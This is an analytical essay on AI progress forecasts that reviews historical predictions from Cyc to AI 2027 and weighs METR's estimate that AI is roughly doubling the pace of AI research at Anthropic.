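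OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents, so the rise since March may not be due to better ability alone. With the two success rates above, moving a tenth of all tasks from serving code to monitoring would raise the overall rate by 5.4 percentage points without any improvement in the AI. But researchers who come to trust agents may also give them harder tasks, which would hide some of the progress.

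How much time these agents save depends on what happens after a failure. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, reviewing the agent's work takes half an hour, and the person starts from scratch if the agent failed. With a 46% success rate, the person spends 2.1 hours per task on average and gets about 1.4 times as much done. An 80% success rate would raise that to 2.7 times. Perfect reliability would raise it only to 6 times, because the half-hour of review would remain.

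The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan made a broader objection in response to a similar chart from Anthropic. He argues that delegating tasks isn't the same as automating a whole process, and that automating a process doesn't guarantee faster progress. People can hand work to AI once they understand it well enough to specify it as a task. They are left with the work between tasks, which is hard to define but still essential. He cites software as a precedent. Many companies now have AI write nearly all their code, but they release software only moderately faster and still need engineers. OpenAI also expects overall progress to grow more slowly than its measures of agent use, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

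### Naam's comparison

Some forecasters estimate the newest models' horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, because METR's old suite couldn't measure those models well. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), the writer Ramez Naam compared these estimates with the length of task the same models could complete inside OpenAI and Google at an 80% success rate. The benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the original *AI 2027* scenario, the ratios were 111 and 114.

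Naam also gives an ECI-based horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is close to the 16 minutes in the table above, so the very short internal horizon doesn't seem to be peculiar to Naam's method. The ratios of 133 and 177 are less informative than 33 and 41 because they also include any lead that other companies' models had.

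Naam thinks the gap exists because benchmarks favour tasks with clear success and failure, whereas real work is messy. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when a program scored it. Its newer tasks that call for judgement are one attempt to narrow the gap.

The 80% threshold makes the gap look larger than a 50% threshold would. Inside OpenAI, success falls only slowly as tasks get longer, because many short tasks fail for reasons unrelated to their length, so only very short tasks reach an 80% success rate. In the table, the 50% horizon is about eight times the 80% horizon, compared with 5.5 times for GPT-5 on METR's tests. If the benchmark ratio is still about 5.5, Naam's factor of 33 would shrink to about 22 at a 50% success rate, which is still very large.

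One of the three objections Naam lists is that the ECI might not be the ideal measure. Converting it into hours is imprecise, especially for horizons longer than METR can measure well. But even if the conversion gave horizons three times too long, OpenAI's ratio would still be 11.

Another possible explanation is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Those two companies' internal figures would then be a poor guide to the best AI, but this wouldn't explain why OpenAI's own models do so much better on benchmarks than on work inside OpenAI. Naam complains that Anthropic hasn't published comparable data, so outsiders can't check how far ahead it is.

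The last objection is that some of the tasks may be impossible, for example because they require a permission the agent doesn't have. If 15% of OpenAI's tasks in each band were like this, the agents would have completed 54% and 41% of the possible ones, and their 80% horizon on those would be 34 minutes instead of 16, which would halve the gap. It seems fair to leave such tasks out when comparing AI's skill with its test results, since METR tries to remove broken tasks from its own suite. But someone forecasting when AI will take over research should keep them in, because a person still has to help with tasks that are impossible only for an agent working alone.

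A forecast of exponential growth can still hold with a 33-fold gap between the benchmark and real work, as long as the gap stays the same size. Real work would then lag by about five doublings, or 22 months at one doubling every 131 days, and a forecaster could add that delay to the predicted date. A widening gap would be more serious, because the delay would keep growing. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's trend predicted.

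OpenAI's success rates support this only in part. In the rough fit above, the 80% horizon grew only 30% in seven months, which agrees with Naam, but the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's 131 days. The 80% horizon is also sensitive to small changes in the data, because it is far shorter than the shortest tasks measured. If agents had completed 14% of the longer tasks in March instead of 13%, the 80% horizon would be 9 minutes instead of 13, and its doubling time would fall from about 18 months to 8. The same change would shorten the 50% horizon's doubling time only from 5.0 months to 4.3. Monthly success rates on tasks of ten minutes to an hour, with a fixed mix of work, would show much more clearly whether reliability is falling behind.

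## How AI forecasts and the objections to them have fared

AI forecasters have relied on one driver after another since the 1980s, and critics have usually replied that something was missing. Most of the predicted dates are still in the future, so we can't grade those forecasts yet. But we can check whether each driver grew as expected, whether its growth made AI more capable, and whether the gap critics pointed to held AI back.

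### Hand-coded knowledge

Douglas Lenat started the Cyc project in 1984 because he thought computers lacked common sense mainly because they hadn't been given enough facts. His team wrote down everyday knowledge as logical rules, for example that nobody can be in two places at once. In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would need about 250,000 rules, and he expected it to contain enough knowledge by the mid-1990s to learn the rest by reading. By 2017 his team had spent more than a thousand person-years entering over 20 million rules and other statements, but Cyc still couldn't learn that way.

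Lenat's team wrote almost a hundred times as many rules as planned, but their system didn't gain the ability he had forecast, which was to pick up everyday knowledge by reading. Lenat had assumed that enough rules would produce understanding, and his team had no measure of capability that might have revealed the mistake early. Language models gained this ability without hand-written rules, about 25 years after the date he had forecast.

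### Hardware

In the 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec extrapolated the falling price of computing. From the computation needed to do the retina's work, he estimated that matching the whole brain would take about 10¹³ operations a second. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed by 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. Both machines arrived early. Virginia Tech built a supercomputer that fast for about $5 million in 2003, and by 2017 a graphics card costing less than $1,000 could match the speed.

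But nobody in 2003 knew how to make that supercomputer think like a person. Moravec had estimated the computation needed to run a mind, which is far less than it takes to train one. Training GPT-4 on a machine of that speed would have taken about 63,000 years.

Moravec's forecast that human-level robots would be common within fifty years stays open until 2038. He was right that cheap hardware would matter enormously. Epoch AI points out that researchers proposed many of today's successful methods decades before they had enough computation to make them competitive.

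### Training computation measured against the brain

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on "biological anchors" dealt with training directly. She asked when a developer could afford to train a transformative model, meaning one whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Epoch AI explains how she used biology to make six estimates of the computation this would take with the methods of 2020:

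| Anchor | Operations (median) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| What one brain computes from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon (up to 17 minutes) | 10³² | 15% |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon (17 minutes to 12 days) | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon (12 days to 32 years) | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
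| Everything nervous systems computed during evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

"Horizon" here means roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse, measured by how long a person would need to take in the same data. This is different from METR's time horizon. Cotra assigned the remaining 10% of the weight to the possibility that all six estimates were too low.

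She then extrapolated three trends. Better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years, the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, and spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025 until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP. This gave an 8% chance of a transformative model before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100.

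According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the strange anchors that critics often attacked caused little of the error. Keeping only the anchor based on a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days would have given almost the same dates. Cotra's mistake was to underestimate the growth of effective computation. She expected it to grow about 3.6-fold a year, including a factor of 1.3 from better algorithms, but it grew 10.7-fold, including a factor of 3.0 from algorithms.

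A simple calculation shows how much this matters. GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations in 2020. At 3.6-fold a year, effective computation would reach the medium-horizon estimate in about 21 years. At 10.7-fold it would take 11. If we correct only the figure for algorithms, it takes about 12.5 years, so that one input explains most of the gap. (Cotra's median was later than this calculation suggests because she expected growth to slow and gave weight to larger anchors.)

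Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mostly on one study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 model halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for a transformative model because researchers can't optimise for it as directly as for a narrow benchmark. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks, where more improvements remain. Cotra warned that she had spent less time on this input than on the other main ones.

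The blogger Nostalgebraist noticed the weakness at the time but mentioned it almost as an aside to a complaint about Moore's law that turned out to matter less. Another critic, Eliezer Yudkowsky, expected a new paradigm to make the calculation irrelevant. In Astral Codex Ten's view, no such shift has happened, but Yudkowsky deserves credit for arguing that AI could arrive before 2050 by more than one route.

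Two years later, *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) put the chance of transformative AI at 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 (up from 15%) and 60% by 2050. Cotra's main reason was that she had lowered the bar for transformative AI to an AI that automated most AI research, because it would speed up everything else. She had also underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by nearly a factor of ten, equivalent to a little under two years of growth at the rate she assumed. In the comments, a reader asked whether she still thought algorithmic efficiency doubled only every 2.5 years, since newer data suggested it doubled every year.

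### The scale-up of reinforcement learning

By August 2025, the scale-up of reinforcement learning had not produced the eight-hour time horizons that some people had expected. That month, ryan_greenblatt judged very short timelines about half as likely as before, and lowered the chance of AI fully automating AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%. Greenblatt now forecast that time horizons would double about every 170 days for the next two years.

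That revision came to look too cautious. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, so the eight-hour horizon had arrived no more than about six months late. Doubling every 170 days from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes gives less than 5 hours by then, or a little over 7 if we start from METR's later, higher estimate for GPT-5. The 7-hour figure falls inside the very wide interval for Opus 4.6, so the 170-day forecast may not have been far off. Even so, the missed date was weaker evidence against the driver than it seemed in August 2025.

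Another forecast, from February 2026, was that the fast growth would soon end. Time horizons had been growing about tenfold a year since 2024, compared with about threefold before. The forecaster thought much of the difference came from companies moving computation into reinforcement learning, which they could not keep doing for much longer. He or she expected growth to start slowing in 2026 and to return in 2027 to the old rate of one doubling every seven months.

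The reasoning is good, but METR's November estimate of the doubling time was still 3.6 months. A slowdown in the last few months can be missed by a fitted trend, and the forecast period has another year left. The forecast could also be wrong even if reinforcement learning does slow down, because pretraining began to improve faster in 2026.

### *AI 2027* and later revisions

The *AI 2027* scenario of April 2025 depends on several drivers, above all on AI speeding up AI research. The AI Futures Project included many numbers so people could check them later. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared how fast each quantity had changed with how fast it changes in the scenario. In February 2026 the overall pace was about 65% of the scenario's.

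The accuracy of individual predictions varied widely. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing problems in real software, was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 but reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. Time horizons grew at 66% of the pace shown on the project's original graph, but that graph contained an error, and they grew at 104% of the pace the underlying model implied.

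Coding uplift scored only 17%. In a discussion at Second Thoughts, someone from the *AI 2027* side said this was mostly because the forecasters had since lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping programmers in early 2025, so they had been wrong more about the starting point than about the growth.

By August 2026 the project put the overall pace at 70–90%. Some of that increase came from new data, but the project had also removed older predictions from the calculation, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had come in well below forecast. The mid-2026 part of the scenario matched events less closely than the earlier parts. For example, the scenario has the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects, which had apparently not happened.

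In the scenario, AI takes over coding around the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would take 32 months, until late 2027. At 75% it would take 28 months (August 2027), and at 90% it would take 23 (March 2027).

This conversion assumes that the pace will stay the same. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in chips and staff to slow. Allowing for that moved the period between full coding automation and superintelligence from "late 2027 to mid-2029" to "mid-2028 to mid-2030". The grades also provide little evidence about the scenario's boldest claim, that AI research will speed up enormously once AI does most of it, because events in 2025 could hardly test that claim.

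The project's own forecasts have moved both later and earlier. When *AI 2027* came out, Eli Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder was 2030. By the end of 2025, Lifland's median for the Automated Coder, a slightly easier milestone, was early 2032. It moved to mid-2030 by April 2026 and January 2030 by August, about where it had started. Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast also moved later during 2025. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* links to a press report headlined "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity".

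Kokotajlo moved back to earlier dates in April only partly because of the trend in time horizons. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo shortened the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Kokotajlo was also impressed enough by Opus 4.6 to lower the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. At one doubling every four months, the lower threshold alone brings the date forward by about six months, roughly a third of the revision.

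Cotra revised a forecast after only seven weeks. In January 2026 she predicted that the longest 50% time horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours. She knew that recent growth might be faster, but she was unsure and added only a few hours to the trend's figure. In March, after the result for Opus 4.6, she wrote that the forecast already looked much too low and guessed that the year-end figure would be over 100 hours. Todd's forecasts had been too low for the same reason.

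Her predictions for 2025 had been much better. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews calls them very accurate and says their main error was underestimating revenue. Matthews also defends Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecasts, noting that AI infrastructure spending was on track to reach $650–700 billion in 2026, above the $520 billion Aschenbrenner had projected.

One company forecast is nearly due. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tried to define this more precisely and was sceptical. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis meets that standard in mathematics. But the forecast covers most disciplines, and models still did badly in 2026 at judging research proposals and designing evaluations.

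### The bear case

Critics have rarely made predictions as specific as those in *AI 2027*. An exception is Thane Ruthenis, who argued in *A Bear Case* (March 2025) that no known way of improving language models would lead to AGI.

Some of these predictions were wrong. Ruthenis expected larger pretrained models to bring only "subtle quality-of-life improvements and meaningless benchmark jumps", and thought that reports of AI making discoveries on its own would prove misleading or cherry-picked. AI has since solved famous open problems. A mathematician guided much of the work on the Riemann hypothesis, but the result was not misleading.

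The central claim has done better. Ruthenis predicted that reinforcement learning would not "meaningfully generalize beyond domains with easy verification". Yin and colleagues found some transfer from checkable mathematics to conversation, but people can still argue about whether that transfer is "meaningful".

Ruthenis also named an exception, which was that if mathematics were "solved", the consequences would be hard to estimate and might invalidate the other predictions. Ruthenis expected this not to happen. Nobody defined "solved", and a proof of one great conjecture doesn't mean that AI can do everything mathematicians do. But such a proof is close enough to "solved" that anyone who still relies on the bear case should explain why the exception doesn't apply.

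One of the predictions was too optimistic about AI. Ruthenis mostly expected AI to beat the FrontierMath problems by the end of 2025, but it did so about nine months later. The overall forecast, that AGI was roughly 5 to 15 years away and would need a new idea, is still open.

### Lists of unsolved problems

Other critics list abilities that AI lacks, such as learning from a few examples or having original ideas. The LessWrong debate *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025) examines how far such a list can support a forecast. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen complained that people who expect AGI soon see AI doing more and more tasks and conclude that it will soon do truly novel ones, without saying why the trend should extend that far.

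Benson-Tilsen's opponent, Abram Demski, agreed that the models of July 2025 were weak at novel work. The models explained category theory, a branch of mathematics, as well as a good textbook, but made basic mistakes when asked to apply it in an unfamiliar way. Their proofs of new theorems often assumed what they were supposed to prove, and newer models made the same error in ways that were harder to spot. Models that write proofs in Lean, a language that checks proofs automatically, have overcome this weakness because Lean rejects such proofs.

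On learning from few examples, Demski pointed to the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train models on about as much text as a person learns from. Some of these models performed about as well as GPT-2. This shows that models can learn from much less data than companies usually give them, though GPT-2 is a low standard.

An audience member compared Demski's replies to whack-a-mole, saying that Demski could suggest a fix for each weakness Benson-Tilsen named but should then expect others that nobody had thought of. Demski answered that AI researchers can try again whenever something fails, and that they don't have to fix everything because an AI that is good enough at AI research can help with the rest. This is a good answer to someone who thinks the problems will never be solved, but it is less helpful for choosing a date because every new attempt takes time.

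Lists of this kind can't justify extreme confidence either. Bouchard, who wrote one called "Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI", thinks that AGI in the next decade is much less than 0.01% likely. If AGI required solving five independent problems, a 0.01% chance of solving them all within ten years would mean that each had only about a 16% chance of being solved. But the problems aren't independent, because one new method might solve several of them. Developers might also find a way around others.

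The logarithmic rule, a standard way of scoring forecasts, also heavily penalizes such confidence when it proves wrong. If AGI doesn't arrive, a forecaster who gave it a 0.01% chance scores slightly better than one who gave it 10%. If it does arrive, the first forecaster scores worse, by a margin about 66 times as large. Saying 0.01% therefore gives a better expected score than saying 10% only if the true chance is below about 1.5%.

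Some of the listed abilities have no agreed test. Benson-Tilsen distinguishes ideas that a mind forms for itself from ideas it copies, and notes that children work out for themselves what a chair is, although everyone around them already knows. To apply this distinction to a language model, we would have to know which ideas it could have taken from its training text. Until someone finds a way to determine this, a critic can say of any new result that the model didn't originate it.

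### Tests that were meant to be hard

A benchmark is a fairer way to settle such an argument because everyone can see the score. Four recent ones were especially hard for AI when they appeared. ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 test reasoning on unfamiliar puzzles, and people could solve every environment in ARC-AGI-3. Humanity's Last Exam has difficult questions from many academic fields. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI completes real freelance projects at least as well as a professional.

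The early scores come from the papers that introduced the tests: *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, 2025), *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan and colleagues, 2025) and *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025). The November 2026 scores for the two ARC tests come from Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Those for Humanity's Last Exam and Remote Labor Index come from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

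| Test | Early score | November 2026 | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% | 95.8% | 18 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | under 1% | 79% | 8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8% | 74.2% | 22 |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% | 41.3% | 13 |

The ARC-AGI-3 figure is for Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard setup. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on that setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models.

Anyone who expected these tests to stay hard for AI for years was wrong. But the tests' makers chose tasks that AI did badly, so scores had little room to fall, and companies can train models for a test once they know about it. A high score on ARC-AGI-2 refutes the claim that language models can't solve such puzzles, but it is much weaker evidence against the broader claim that they can't cope with novelty, which was why many people cared about the test.

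AI still fails more than half of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, the test closest to real jobs, but the scores don't show that AI is improving more slowly at realistic work. Its odds of success on the index rose about 27-fold in 13 months, while its odds on Humanity's Last Exam rose about 33-fold in 22 months, with AI using tools in the latest result. AI started from a lower score on the freelance projects and has had less time to improve on them.

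### Which objections have lasted

Most of the objections that failed were claims that AI could not achieve a particular feat, such as proving a famous conjecture or scoring high on a puzzle test. The shortage of training text was real, but the prediction that it would halt progress also failed, because companies found other ways to improve their models.

Objections that AI can't work reliably have held up longer. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, counts 16 of 17 "high confidence" predictions about 2025 as correct, and notes that AI agents were unreliable that year. OpenAI's agents still failed most half-day tasks in October 2026. Older forecasts had similar trouble. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. AI did become good at reading many kinds of scan, but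 hospitals still employ radiologists, who do much more than read scans. Several self-driving car companies promised widespread driverless cars years too early.

But an objection that holds today may not hold for long. OpenAI's agents, for example, had nearly tripled their success rate on half-day tasks since March. A critic who argues for a later date because agents are unreliable has to say how fast reliability is improving and how much of it the forecast capability requires, and few have. Marcus's prediction that AGI won't arrive in 2026 or 2027 is more useful than a general complaint about unreliable agents because it includes a date.

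### Hindsight and the choice of cases

These cases aren't a random sample. People remember Cyc because it failed so thoroughly, and they still discuss *AI 2027* partly because AI has progressed quickly since. If progress had stalled in 2025, a history like this one would probably give more space to driverless cars and less to time horizons. The Argument reviewed predictions about 2025 and found that those based on "vibes" had done badly. Such predictions may really be worse than careful numerical forecasts, but people who write down numerical forecasts are also easier to find and credit afterwards.

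Many of the graders also had a stake in the result. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own scenario, and Marcus graded his own predictions, much as Kurzweil did. All of them published details that others can check, but they still chose how to count near misses and, for *AI 2027*, which predictions to keep.

Even an outside grader may judge a forecast by current opinion. Astral Codex Ten describes Cotra's date as about twenty years too late, although 2050 is a long way off and nobody has built a transformative model. Its evidence is that a later version of Cotra's model, rerun with measured growth rates, gives AGI in 2030, which matches what many forecasters now expect. The error about algorithms is established, but the date will turn out to be about twenty years too late only if those forecasters are right.

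Forecasters also influence one another. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten pointed out that Cotra later changed her estimates in the same direction as the mood around her, perhaps because of social pressure. Cotra had discussed this risk in 2022. She thought she might change her mind too slowly, because a large revision would make her earlier work look worse, or too quickly, because most people around her expected AI soon and almost nobody criticised her dates for being too early. When several forecasters move to earlier dates, their revisions are therefore not independent pieces of evidence.

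Schubert (2026), in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, argues that caution no longer clearly favours late dates. Sceptics used to ask for clear empirical trends instead of speculation, and forecasters now have such trends. This is a fair point about which side has to justify its view, but the trends still have to carry over to what is being forecast.

Simple counts of right and wrong predictions favour sceptics until the predicted event happens. Suppose AGI arrives in the tenth year from now. A sceptic who says every January that it won't arrive that year will be right nine times out of ten. A forecaster who says every January that it will arrive within five years will be right only five times, but will have given five years of correct warning.

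## Checking a current forecast: superhuman AI researchers in 2027

On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts much earlier. Lifland and colleagues, who wrote the update, now all think that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, assuming nobody substantially and deliberately slows AI down. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than have the best human researchers in the world working without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest in the group, gave only a 50% chance of this before 2029. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

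The driver is AI's own contribution to AI research. Better AI makes researchers faster, so they build the next AI sooner. The four premises of a single-mechanism forecast lead to six questions about it:

1. What has to happen for the forecast to come true, and could outsiders tell?
2. Is the driver growing, and why?
3. Will further growth raise AI's abilities as much as past growth did?
4. Does the capability measure track the abilities that the target requires?
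5. What else does the target require, and could it come late?
6. Do the arguments for the date rest on the same evidence?

The target has a clearer definition than "AGI" usually gets, but the definition depends on a choice between the AI and human researchers that no company will ever face, since a company with such an AI can keep its researchers too. Someone grading the forecast in January 2028 would have to infer which the company would choose from how much its remaining human researchers still contribute, and only the company would have good data on that.

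### METR's evidence from Anthropic

The forecasters say that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published five days before their forecast, influenced them more than anything else. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the assessment in detail.

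The capability measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimates that this score has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR warns that the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the speed-up. It also warns that Anthropic's models are approaching the maximum score on the benchmarks.

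It matters whether the index jumped once or has been climbing faster, because a forecaster shouldn't extrapolate a one-off jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that someone looking only at released models could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a one-off jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. Anthropic's unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend, and adding the latest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. But METR didn't try these models itself; it worked from Anthropic's scores, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

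METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI accounts for 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72, of the increase, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues also use this figure. At the low end of METR's range, a pace of 1.3, the same calculation gives only 1.24. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year. The report is therefore very surprising if METR's central estimate is right, but hardly surprising if the true figure is near the bottom of its range.

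Outsiders can't narrow this down, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying its release could help other AI developers. The redactions include METR's reasons for the 80%. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

There are still good reasons to take the estimate seriously. METR saw far more than any previous outside evaluator, and it takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free use of their models, as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic's own figures were similar. In a public document in August, it said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in an unpublished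 version was just below 2, which it thought more likely too high than too low, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR also said in a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that it was plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### How much faster are the researchers?

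To double the pace of overall AI progress, AI must speed up researchers by much more than a factor of 2. Cotra (2026) estimates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes partly from larger training runs, which have not been growing any faster, so algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast, and Cotra allows for a factor of 2 to 3. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power stays on its old trend, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or 4 to 9 times. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so after several months at the new pace, the speed-up in labour may have to be about 10 times.

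Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times from their internal models, which fits. But people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. METR (2026) found that in early 2025, open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they used AI. Its later study found some speed-up, but METR again warned that developers' own estimates can be quite unreliable. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research took the same view of an earlier Anthropic survey, guessing that the real speed-up was about 1.55 times when the staff's average answer was 4.

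Other evidence doesn't rely on self-reports but has its own problems. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, concludes from this that coding agents alone must have made researchers more than twice as fast, provided that each line of code is as good and as concise as it used to be. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. AI-written code is often wordier than code people write, so the assumption about conciseness may not hold.

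METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a small pilot in which participants had eight hours of working time to make a program for fine-tuning a model run faster, using a randomly assigned AI. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The two models came out about four months apart, so this supports the claim that AI's help is growing quickly. But the pilot had only one task, and a program's running time is the kind of result that AI can measure and improve on its own. Nobody worked without AI, so the experiment can't show the total speed-up from using AI.

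### AI or more chips?

METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. But a company can keep its training runs on the old trend while giving its researchers many more chips for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic had every reason to do this, because researchers who test ideas faster can make use of more chips. Tadepalli uses a formula of Greenblatt's, in which

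software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (experimental computing power)^0.45.

If AI makes researchers K times as productive and the company gives them K times the computing power, labour accounts for 55% of the gain and computing power for 45%. AI's share of the whole acceleration then falls from METR's 80% to 44%.

This argument is about what Anthropic should have done, and the public evidence doesn't show how many chips its researchers received. The company may have been unable to get enough, or may have needed them to serve customers. One could also credit AI with the entire gain, because without it researchers would have had fewer ideas to test on the extra chips.

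The forecast depends on whether the growth can continue. A company can shift chips into experiments only until it runs short elsewhere, much as it can shift computation into reinforcement learning only once. Giving experiments more computing power also changes Cotra's calculation. If algorithms improved 2.5 times as fast and experiments stayed on trend, labour would have to be about 6 times (2.5²) as productive. If experiments instead had twice the computing power of the trend, labour would have to be only about 3 times as productive, which would put AI much further from replacing researchers.

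Some of the acceleration may have come from neither. Epoch AI attributes an earlier speed-up in its own measures to reasoning models. These came from a better training method, which people could have found without help from AI. METR also thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025.

### Six routes to a date

Lifland and colleagues estimate when the Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive in several ways:

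| Method | What it extrapolates | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | The recent pace of progress, with no further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | The speed-ups staff report, growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | The share of Anthropic's research done at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per index point | How much more each point of ability now adds to uplift | July or December 2027 |
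| Tom Davidson's toy model | A feedback loop in software that sustains itself | During 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, filtered | Simulations in which AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast in November 2026 | February 2027 |

A rough calculation shows how much the recent pace matters, even if it never increases again. In August, Kokotajlo's 50% date was about the end of 2028, or 26 months after the November forecast. At twice the expected speed, that progress would take 13 months and finish by December 2027. At 1.3 times the expected speed it would finish in the middle of 2028, and at 3 times in July 2027. These dates are somewhat too early, because Kokotajlo's August forecast already included some speed-up from AI. The date therefore varies by about a year across METR's range, without any further assumption.

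We can imitate the extrapolation of automation levels with the two figures given earlier for the share of Anthropic's work that AI does with only high-level supervision, 1% in March 2026 and 26% in August. A straight line through these points reaches 100% in November 2027. An S-shaped curve through the same points reaches 95% in February 2027, and a curve that levels off at 80% never reaches either level. We can't tell from two points which curve to use, and the last few per cent matter most, since by Amdahl's law a small share of work that only people can do may take up most of the total time.

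The two dates for uplift per index point rest on different assumptions about past uplift, and the lower assumption gives the earlier date. If the speed-ups that staff report are accurate, the date is December 2027. If AI contributed almost nothing to research a year ago, nearly all of its present contribution is recent, so uplift has risen more steeply and the date is July.

Davidson's model predicts superintelligence in about a year if AI research can keep accelerating without more chips, but it can't be used to confirm that research will keep accelerating this way.

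The earliest date, February 2027, needs the most care. The AI Futures Model runs many simulations with different values for its uncertain inputs. In November its developers kept those that matched METR's estimates of AI's effect, and February 2027 was the median for simulations that matched 1.7x. These simulations are unusual, because a speed-up that large had less than a 4% chance in the original model, even with Kokotajlo's settings. In the typical one of these, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher in September. The tests of research taste described earlier give mixed evidence on whether it did. AI beat experts at designing experiments with a numerical score, but did barely better than guessing when it judged untested proposals.

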